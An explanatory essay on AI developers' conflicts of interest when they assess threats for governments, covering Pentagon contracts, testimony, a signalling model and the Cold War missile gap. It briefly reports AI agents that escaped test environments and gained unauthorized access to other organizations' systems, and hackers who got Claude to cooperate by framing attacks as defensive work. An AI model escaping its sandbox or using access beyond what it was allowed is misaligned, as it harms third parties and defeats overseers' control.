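# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Assess AI Threats for Governments

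## What do AI developers tell governments about threats, and where is the conflict of interest?

Governments that want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence is, or what an enemy could do with it, often ask AI developers, the companies that train their own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These governments want a threat assessment, which is a judgement, given to people who must act on it, of what an adversary or a technology can do, how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The same companies sell AI to governments and are subject to the rules that governments write. They therefore have a conflict of interest, which means that an adviser stands to gain or lose by the advice given, whether or not the advice is distorted.

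### The July 2025 agreements

The fullest written example dates from July 2025, when the US Department of Defense announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office that made the awards, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), exists to speed up the military's use of AI. Its announcement (CDAO, 2025) gave the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, and did not mention companies giving advice about threats. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the work would support. Anthropic gave more detail about its own award, saying that it would, among other things, work with defence experts to anticipate hostile uses of AI, and it advertised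 its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities".

The contract texts became public in September 2026 with The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that covers both sides. The companies give the military access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google's agreement commits the company to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its future plans for AI. A company that advises the Pentagon on AI strategy can therefore also learn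 what the Pentagon intends to buy.

Some clauses deal with threats directly. The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". "Threat ideation" presumably means organized brainstorming about what an attacker might try or what might go wrong. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises played as games. Google was also to brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" of the United States, in classified and unclassified settings.

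The Pentagon asks for developers' help because, according to the contracts, they have "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI and could help the military avoid strategic surprise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that Washington funded and helped to develop earlier emerging technologies, whereas critical information about frontier AI is "siloed in private companies". Developers see the next models first, and until a model is released, nobody outside the company can examine it without the company's permission. An official who needs to know what AI will be able to do in six months therefore has few other sources.

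That reason is good for some of the clauses but weaker for others. A company learns little about what a foreign military is doing from an early look at its own next model. If Google has something to offer there, it comes from defending its own services. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) introduced himself to Congress as part of a Google team that builds the technology to keep "billions of people safe online", and a team like that sees many attacks.

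The documents are contract paperwork, so they show what the Pentagon ordered. It remains unknown whether the exercises took place, what the companies told officials and whether anyone acted on it. The government also heavily redacted many of the pages. Later versions of the agreements add deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Those deliverables may or may not include more advisory work. The government also removed in full a section headed "System Oversight" from an amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026. The documents that The Intercept has received on Google and xAI contain no such section, but it is still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

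*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's amended contract, labelled P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom refuse a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this document was a draft that was never in force, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. There are some reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate page, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version labelled P00003 but does not show which text that was. The dispute is about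 how a model should behave and does not affect the clauses on forecasting and strategy.

The companies at first stood to gain less than the headline figure suggests. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards published a month before the joint announcement, lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or about one per cent, committed at the time of award. Also on June 16, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, an initiative to bring its tools to public servants across the country. The larger potential gain was from work that might follow the prototypes. OpenAI's award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside much of ordinary procurement law (whether the rules on advisers' conflicts cover it is a separate question), and Anthropic describes its own award in the same terms. The Bulletin of the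 Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that Congress used the 2016 National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly defence law, to let the Pentagon move successful prototype agreements of this kind straight into production, often without another round of competition.

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI reached further agreements to put their models on classified networks. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over terms of use, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported its impending removal from classified work. The conflict of interest is clearest in the clause under which the companies comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, because it has them advising a customer on how to adopt the product they sell. The forecasting clause creates a different conflict. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist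 at the AI Now Institute, pointed out to The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a stake in what it finds.

### Other channels of advice

Developers give governments most of their information about threats outside defence contracts, and testimony to legislatures is the most visible route. In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the House committee on competition with China that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning would not be enough unless developers also got safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

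Developers also publish reports on how criminals or foreign agents have misused their models, and these reports can set a legislature's agenda. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations around the world. Three Republican chairmen cited that report in letters calling Anthropic and two other companies to a hearing, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The committee's official record of the hearing on 17 December 2025, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists four witnesses: an Anthropic department head, a Google vice president, the chief executive of Quantum XChange and a founding partner of Seven Hill Ventures. None came from a government agency or a university. Members concentrated on the Anthropic report,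 according to *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, an account by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Anthropic had therefore supplied both the finding that prompted the hearing and one of the experts who explained it.

Policy submissions are a third route, and they can reach people beyond their addressees. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about the stakes of American leadership in AI. That same month, Google and Anthropic published reports on distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cited all three documents in the footnotes to his testimony before the same committee in April. Legislators who hear from a think tank may therefore be getting a developer's evidence indirectly.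 Companies also press their views through lobbyists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists followed nine AI firms that either had recent CDAO awards or owned large stakes in companies that did, and found that their spending on defence lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in ten years.

Private briefings are harder to examine. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that the companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. If that is right, officials were hearing about dangers and sales from the same people in the same weeks. Some advisers also hold formal seats, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who sits on the Pentagon's new Defense Policy Board and whose firm backs defence technology companies. Andreessen is not an AI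 developer, but his advice raises the same question about conflicts of interest.

In the remaining channel, a developer hands over the model so officials can assess it themselves. The US Commerce Department has a testing body for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET recommends that CAISI and the national laboratories continue using classified data to test what frontier models could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, since no company could run such tests alone. President Trump has also signed an executive order asking companies to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Officials rely much less on the company's opinion in this channel, but they still depend heavily on its cooperation because compliance with the order is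 voluntary.

### Three objects of assessment

A developer may assess at least three kinds of threat for a government: rival states' AI, attacks by people using AI, and the dangers of its own models. The developer has different evidence about each, and each calls for different government decisions.

One threat that AI developers assess for governments is rival states' AI, including how good Chinese models are, how quickly they are catching up and what a foreign army might do with them. The answers matter for decisions about export controls, public spending and how fast the military adopts AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor within American control in whether China closes the gap. This claim is both a threat assessment and a policy recommendation. A company that trains frontier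 models is well placed to judge how much chips matter, but it has no inside view of Chinese laboratories, and intelligence agencies ought to know more about those than it does.

When people use AI to carry out attacks, the developer may be the only one with direct evidence, because its records show what a user asked for and what the model produced. In the case that Anthropic reported, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security tasks for legitimate companies, and few people outside Anthropic could have found that out. But a criminal who uses a competitor's model, or who downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, leaves nothing in Anthropic's records, so any estimate of how common AI-assisted attacks are has to go well beyond what one company can observe.

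When a developer tells a government about the dangers of its own models, it holds nearly all the evidence and is also the party being judged. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). An honest answer could lead to hearings, new rules or lost customers.

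The second and third of these overlap, since misuse of a model is also a danger of that model. The useful way to separate them is by the question the government is trying to answer. "AI will soon help amateurs make biological weapons" is a claim about attackers and about the technology in general, while "Our new model will not give them that help" is a claim about a product. The same company may well make both claims, and its interests in them probably differ.

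A single event can also raise all three questions. The 2025 hacking campaign is evidence about China's intentions, about what attackers can now do with AI and about how easily they could misuse Claude. The House committee called it a "PRC Cyber Operation" in the title of its press release, which emphasizes China's role. The committee could just as accurately have described it as a failure of an American company's safeguards.

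The forecasting clause in the Pentagon agreements is ambiguous in the same way. The Intercept reads it as covering dangers that the companies' own products might pose, while Anthropic wrote publicly about anticipating how adversaries might use AI. The contract language refers to risks associated with upcoming frontier models, which fits both readings. The contracts therefore don't show whether the Pentagon was getting warnings about other people, disclosures about the companies' own products, or both.

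### Conflict and distortion

A conflict of interest depends on someone's position, so a contract and a price list are enough to establish it, without knowing whether the advice is good. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a conflict when recommending one, even if the patient needs it. The four developers had a conflict when they signed the agreements, before any of them had given a briefing under those agreements.

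Showing that advice is distorted requires comparing it with the evidence available at the time. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater than that evidence supports, and threat understatement means presenting it as smaller. Later events do not settle by themselves whether advice was distorted, because a warning can be well founded even if the attack never comes, and an exaggerated warning can come true by luck.

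Neither failure requires anyone to lie. A company can choose which true things to mention, or give the assessment to people who were already worried (or already relaxed) before they joined. Motive is also very hard to infer from a statement, because the same words can express a belief and serve as a sales pitch. A disinterested person could believe Clark's two points, that America can win the race and that safety matters, but they also suit a company that sells AI to the American government and markets it on safety. When Anthropic announced its Pentagon award, it wrote that its safety testing and usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications".

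A record to check against can sometimes separate them. Nobody who wasn't present can check Google's classified briefings on adversaries. A developer usually decides how much of the evidence about its own models anyone else sees. Public claims about China's progress, or about what AI will soon let attackers do, are easier to test because they are dated and others were studying the same questions at the time.

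## Which way do a developer's interests push its assessments?

AI developers usually gain when a government worries about China and lose when it worries about a model they are selling. Concern about hackers and criminals using AI helps some developers and hurts others. An official who assumed that developers always exaggerate threats would therefore adjust some of their assessments in the wrong direction.

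### Who gains from a high estimate?

A high estimate of China's AI gives Washington reasons to subsidize American developers, buy more from them and regulate them less. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians both promote the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. OpenAI and Google both answered a federal request for ideas on AI policy in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. Abiri opposes deregulation and picked quotations that suit that argument. But both companies were writing to the government about rules that would bind them. The argument about the race also influenced Congress, which that year considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on state AI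 regulation. Supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without the ban.

Alarm about China also strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips. The controls hold back Chinese developers, who compete with American ones for customers, so a security measure can double as protection from competition. (Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite interest.)

The most useful finding for a developer is probably that America has a narrow lead over China and could lose it. If officials thought China had already won, they might conclude that export controls had failed or that American developers were a poor use of public money. If they thought China was ten years behind, they would see little need to hurry. A developer's interests could therefore push its estimate of China's strength down as well as up.

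For attacks by people using AI, the direction of a developer's interests depends largely on what it sells. A company that sells security tools gains if governments and businesses expect more attacks. A company that charges for access to its models gains if officials blame the attacks on open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, who described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential and, frankly, escalating" and thought some open models were just as good. Limits on open models would reduce that risk. A developer that publishes its own models for download would prefer a low estimate of the threat.

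The safety argument against open models may still be right, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A developer also can't always attribute a threat to another company's product. The hackers described in Anthropic's 2025 report, for example, had used Claude.

A developer's interests are most mixed when it assesses its own models. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). A prospectus has to list whatever could hurt investors, so this one is a fair guide to how the company thinks AI dangers could harm its business. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human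 extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Delayed releases also hurt developers. In June 2026, after the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected intervention. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

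On the other hand, a dangerous model is evidently powerful, and customers pay for power. Ortutay wrote that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how specific the danger is. A warning that AI in general could do terrible things within a few years makes the whole industry sound important and commits the company to nothing. A report that the model now on sale helped someone make a weapon could lose the company contracts and lead to lawsuits. So a developer's interests probably favour overstating the threat from future AI and understating the threat from its current products.

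### Interests other than money

Many people at AI developers believed AI was dangerous before they had anything to sell. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The company also acknowledges in its prospectus that there is fear of catastrophe among its own people.

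Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is more likely than most to apply to a company that aims to prevent this. Their salary can't fully explain a belief they held before they were hired. But a company that attracts such people may have few staff willing to challenge a high estimate of the risk, and anyone who has warned of disaster for years has a reputation at stake.

Working at such a company also requires a second belief, that building dangerous technology there makes the world safer than leaving it to others. This belief pushes assessments the other way, so a person could overestimate the danger of AI in general while underestimating the danger of their colleagues' work. Someone can also hold the first belief without the second. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling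 with our lives". Making staff sell their shares would remove a financial interest but leave both beliefs in place.

### Four ways an interest can distort advice

The crudest way is for a company to tell officials something it knows to be untrue. Proving this would take an earlier internal record that contradicts the statement, and outsiders usually need a leak, a lawsuit or an investigator to get one. Outright lies may well be the rarest problem. *Deceptive Communication*, a CESifo working paper, reports an experiment on how people with a conflict of interest mislead others. It found that they preferred evasion to direct lying, especially when they could tell part of the truth, because they wanted neither to deceive nor to look deceptive. The participants were not corporate staff, but a company also has lawyers to remind it that a false statement to the government can be a crime.

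In selective disclosure, a company tells officials only true things but leaves out evidence that points the other way. Developers have plenty of room to do this. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees. Officials would need a list of every test the company ran, to compare with the results they received, before they could detect what was left out.

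A company can also disclose everything and still favour itself through its choice of question or measure. Someone estimating how far China is behind in AI could compare test scores, numbers of chips or the spread of AI through factories, and might get three different answers. Someone studying biological weapons could test whether a model answers expert questions correctly, or whether it helps a beginner do better in a laboratory. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers little of the risk to people other than investors. That is a real gap, but a prospectus is meant to protect investors, so Anthropic did not simply choose the convenient question. A developer dropping a measure when its results turned unfavourable would be better evidence of a skewed choice. Outside researchers could also repeat an assessment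 with other reasonable measures and see whether the conclusion still held.

The hardest distortion to detect is a sincere belief shaped by the developer's interests, because internal documents would match public statements. Investigators could check sincerity by looking at private conduct, such as whether the company spends its own money guarding against the threat it describes, but a sincere belief can still be wrong. To see whether an interest had shaped the belief, they would need to check many of the company's forecasts for errors that repeatedly favor its profits. Comparing developers with disinterested experts would also help, but those experts often lack access to the evidence. People who recently left the company might be a better comparison because they saw much of the same evidence, though some of them leave with grievances.

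### A model of advice from an interested expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists their standard model of this problem. An adviser knows something that a decision maker does not, and their interests only partly overlap. The adviser can make any claim without penalty, and nobody can check it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one end of a range, with advisers who can hide evidence but cannot lie at the other end. Developers' briefings presumably fall in between.

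Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version that allows exact numbers in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. The severity of a threat is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The government chooses a response on the same scale and wants it to equal the severity. Its loss is the square of the gap between them, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The adviser knows the severity, and its loss is calculated the same way, except that its ideal response is higher than the government's by an amount b, the bias. Suppose b is 0.1 and both sides know it.

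Precise advice soon becomes meaningless. If the severity is 0.4 and the government believes the adviser's figures, the adviser will report 0.5. A government that expects this will subtract 0.1, so the adviser will add 0.2, and so on.

Vague advice can still be credible, because an adviser with only two possible messages cannot exaggerate by a little. Suppose "low" means a severity below 0.3 and "high" means anything above it. The government's best response is the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At a severity of exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a response of 0.4 and has no preference between the two, since each is 0.25 away. At a severity of 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3 and would rather have 0.15 than an overreaction of 0.65. At any severity above 0.3, the adviser prefers 0.65. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, so the arrangement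 is an equilibrium.

For a bias of b, the split falls at 1/2 − 2b. A third message is possible only if 12b is less than 1, so an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can use at most two. Another equilibrium is for the government to ignore the adviser, but this is worse for both.

| Situation | Government's expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No advice (always respond with 0.5) | 0.083 |
| Adviser with a bias of 0.1, two messages | about 0.031 |
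| Unbiased adviser | 0 |

As the bias grows, the "low" range shrinks, and at b = 0.25 it disappears. At that level or above, the adviser conveys nothing, even though it knows the exact answer.

One of the two messages is more informative than the other. With a bias of 0.1 toward a stronger response, "low" places the severity within a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide. If the adviser instead wants a response that is 0.1 too weak, the split moves to 0.7, so "low" covers most of the scale and "high" means that the severity is at least 0.7. By this logic, officials learn more from a developer that profits from fear of China when it says the threat from China is low, and more from a developer describing a model it hopes to release next month when it says the threat is high.

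The government in this example knows the adviser's bias, so its responses are right on average and it loses only detail. If a government takes the adviser's figures at face value, the adviser reports 0.1 too much and the government overreacts by 0.1, except near the top of the scale, where there is less room to exaggerate.

The trusting government has the smaller squared error here, about 0.01 against 0.031. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decision maker does better by delegating to a better-informed expert than by asking for advice, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. At a bias of 0.5, though, trusting the adviser would be worse than ignoring the advice. Officials don't know the size of a developer's bias, and for some questions they can't be sure of its direction.

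Real audiences probably contain both trusting and sceptical listeners. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study an adviser who cannot tell which kind is listening. If severity has no upper limit, the adviser exaggerates by its bias divided by the share of listeners who are trusting. With a bias of 0.1 and half the audience trusting, the exaggeration is 0.2. Sceptics subtract it and learn the truth, while trusting listeners overreact by 0.2, which is more than the adviser wanted. If severity has an upper limit, exaggerated reports bunch up near it and become hard to tell apart. This pattern fits the experiments that Ottaviani and Squintani review, in which people inflated their messages and the highest messages carried less information than low ones.

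Even a strongly biased adviser can be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who earns the same from either of two goods. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that profits equally from alarm about hacking and biological weapons might be honest about which threat is closer. But its advice would be a poor guide to whether officials should worry more about China or about the developer itself.

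### Khlaaf's criticism and warnings against interest

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts have so far offered little evidence and tend to emphasize "self-beneficial" risks, such as a supposed AI arms race and speculative "existential" dangers. Khlaaf warned that relying on such forecasts lets companies decide life-and-death questions that belong to democratic politics.

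The arms race is the stronger example, because almost everything a government does out of alarm about China helps American developers. Existential danger is a more doubtful example. Talk of human extinction makes a product sound powerful, and outsiders can't easily check forecasts about future models. Such talk can also draw attention away from ordinary harms. Kalkar and colleagues note that current plans for independent testing focus much more on catastrophic risks than on everyday ones. But a company that tells a government its technology could kill everyone also invites strict regulation, so profit alone would be a strange reason to say it.

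Khlaaf's critics can reply that a company's warnings deserve more belief when they harm its own interests. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) develops this idea from earlier work by the political scientist Randall Calvert, and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation tells a leader something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. For the same reason, "high" is the precise message when the adviser wants a weak response.

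It is hard to tell which warnings go against a company's interest. By Ortutay's count, Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it included, so long warnings in a prospectus do the company little harm and even help it. Specific admissions are better evidence that a company is warning against its interest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Competitors share none of the blame for that. However, members of Congress had written to Anthropic about such incidents two months earlier, so by October it could hardly have left them out.

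A warning is therefore more credible when the company could have kept quiet, when the warning hurts it more than its competitors, and when the claim is specific enough for someone to check. General statements about the dangers of AI usually meet none of these conditions. A warning that meets all three is mainly evidence that the company is honest. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows the true severity, so an honest warning is also correct, but nobody at an AI developer knows the true chance of a catastrophe. The researcher who gave up a job at Anthropic was very probably sincere but could still be wrong.

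## What did the missile gap show about estimates made by interested parties?

Nobody can yet check most forecasts about AI, but we can check US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers because the US government eventually counted the missiles. Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

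The documents only partly support the idea that interested parties invented the missile threat. The Air Force, which would build much of the American response, made the highest estimates, and people from missile companies advised the agencies. But officials with no missiles to build or sell made much the same mistake.

### The bomber gap

The Air Force had already overestimated Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers called Bisons. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. They estimated the factory's output from its floor space, two shifts of workers and the rate at which American aircraft plants became more efficient. They also assumed that the Soviets would open a second factory. In 1956 the agencies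 predicted that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. American studies suggested that attacking the targets Moscow presumably cared about would take roughly 500 bombers, so the two figures seemed to confirm each other.

Economists at the CIA checked the forecast against the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It had a stake in the answer, since a large Soviet bomber force was a strong argument for a large American one. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA.

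In the autumn of 1957, the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an ICBM. The agencies then cut their forecasts of Soviet bombers, but only because they decided that the Soviets had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan in Bird and Bird, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

### From 500 missiles to 25 launchers

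In December 1957 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Over the next two years they gradually pushed the dates later. The CIA analyst Howard Stoertz called the 1957 estimate the greatest overestimate of the period in a 1968 review, which the agency filed as *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

The US intelligence agencies' most important revision was NIE 11-8-59, which they approved in February 1960. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agencies' agreed written judgement on a question, and any agency that disagrees can record a dissent. The analysts had good evidence about Soviet test flights, which they could track from outside the Soviet Union, but very little about production, and nobody had found an operational ICBM base. They therefore tried to work out how many missiles Soviet leaders would want.

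The Office of the Historian's advance copy of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* sets out the analysts' reasoning. With 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, Moscow could be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Building that many in time would take a "crash" programme that diverted resources from other things Soviet leaders valued. The analysts saw no sign of such a programme, and they doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for one, since enough American forces would survive to retaliate. They therefore estimated a smaller force that could deter the United States, or strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Their range ran from the output of one factory to the output of two.

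| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate of ICBMs on launchers | Agreed estimate of ICBMs on launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The actual numbers come from later CIA analysis that Bird and Bird reprint. For mid-1961, the Air Force's figure falls inside the range that every agency accepted. The agencies disagreed mainly about later years, because they differed over what the Soviets were trying to achieve. In the final version, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), the Air Force's intelligence chief objected that the Soviets would not be content with deterrence. He thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it while keeping their own losses bearable. A country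 with that aim would keep building, which is why his figures rise above the others after 1961.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range. The best guess of Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, was that the Soviets would have 400 ICBMs by mid-1963. The Air Force raised its figure to 700, while the Army and Navy chose 200.

Better evidence arrived soon afterwards. U-2 spy planes had stopped flying over the Soviet Union in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. But that August the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about his missiles. By the summer satellites had photographed enough territory to rule out many of the suspected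 bases. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and Stoertz conceded in his review for the CIA that even this was "somewhat high".

The first Soviet ICBM was a good space rocket, but it was clumsy as a weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities, and could not be left fuelled for long. Soviet leaders deployed a handful and waited for a better model. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap.

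### The Hyland Panel

In 1958 and 1959 Dulles asked people from the American missile programme to review the evidence on the Soviet one. Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft chaired the group, which had first met in 1954 and was known as the Hyland Panel. Bird and Bird list the employers of the eight people who met in August 1959.

| Member | Employer |
|---|---|
| Laurence Hyland | Hughes Aircraft |
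| William Perry | Sylvania Electronics Defense Laboratory |
| Albert Wheelon | Space Technology Laboratory |
| William Pickering | Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Charles Irvine | Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the Department of Defense |
| John Medaris | Army Ballistic Missile Agency |
| William Raborn | Navy Special Projects, which was developing the Polaris missile submarine |
| Osmond Ritland | Air Force Ballistic Missile Division |

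Hyland, Perry and Wheelon worked for companies. Wheelon's employer was an offshoot of Ramo-Wooldridge, the firm that oversaw the Air Force's missile contractors. Pickering worked at a laboratory that a university ran for the government. The other four worked for the government, three of them as senior officers in the missile programmes of rival services.

Officials did not always describe the panel accurately. Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 programme, called its members men "from outside the Government" in the CIA memo *Report of Ad Hoc Panel on Status of the Soviet ICBM Program* (1959). A reader might have taken them for independent experts. Dulles was more candid in *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*, telling the president that they were involved in "our own Guided Missile Program". The full membership in 1958 is uncertain because the CIA blacked out the names in the copy it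 released, but Hyland, Irvine and Ritland served in both years.

In the CIA's *Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel on Status of the Soviet ICBM* (November 1958), the panel members thought Soviet testing was about a year ahead of American testing, and that the only safe assumption was that the lead would last. They believed the Soviets could have about 500 missiles by mid-1962, or a year earlier if they gave the work overriding priority. They also called the evidence "dangerously unsatisfactory", especially on factories, training and deployment. They argued that not knowing was a bigger risk to the country than some of the riskier ways of finding out.

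By August 1959 the members had changed their minds about the pace of the Soviet programme, because they had expected 20 to 30 tests since their last meeting and had seen only 15. In their new report, which Dulles passed to Eisenhower, they stated firmly that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. They now expected no more than 400 to 500 missiles, and not until late 1962. They had dropped the crash programme from their estimate but kept most of the missiles they had forecast with it. Judging from the test flights, they thought the first ten missiles were about to enter service, though they had no evidence either way on whether those ten were available yet.

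The panel still had no firm evidence of a factory or base and called the situation "alarming". In a secret annex, *Intelligence Panel Urges Expanded U-2 Reconnaissance to Locate Soviet Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Hyland, 1959) asked for more flights along railway lines in the far north, where a base might be.

The members probably weren't simply trying to sell missiles. A Soviet crash programme would have been the most profitable finding for their employers, but they reported that there wasn't one. They also kept asking for the kind of photographs that eventually ended the scare, though this request may not have been wholly disinterested, since electronics companies could hope for some of the work of collecting intelligence. Their forecast was still far too high. They knew how to build American missiles, but they could not work out from that what Soviet leaders had decided to do.

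The panel met again in September 1961. Hyland and Perry were the only members left from 1959, but the new members included an Air Force general, a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and a vice president of RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. Many members still had a stake in how the Soviet missile threat was judged, but this time they had satellite photographs, which were much better evidence than the panel had in 1959. They concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads, and that the government should substantially lower its view of the threat.

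### Does self-interest explain the error?

The estimates of August 1960 were consistent with the agencies' budget interests. The Air Force's was the highest, those of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, were the lowest, and that of the CIA, which had no missiles, was in between. Bird and Bird write that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them.

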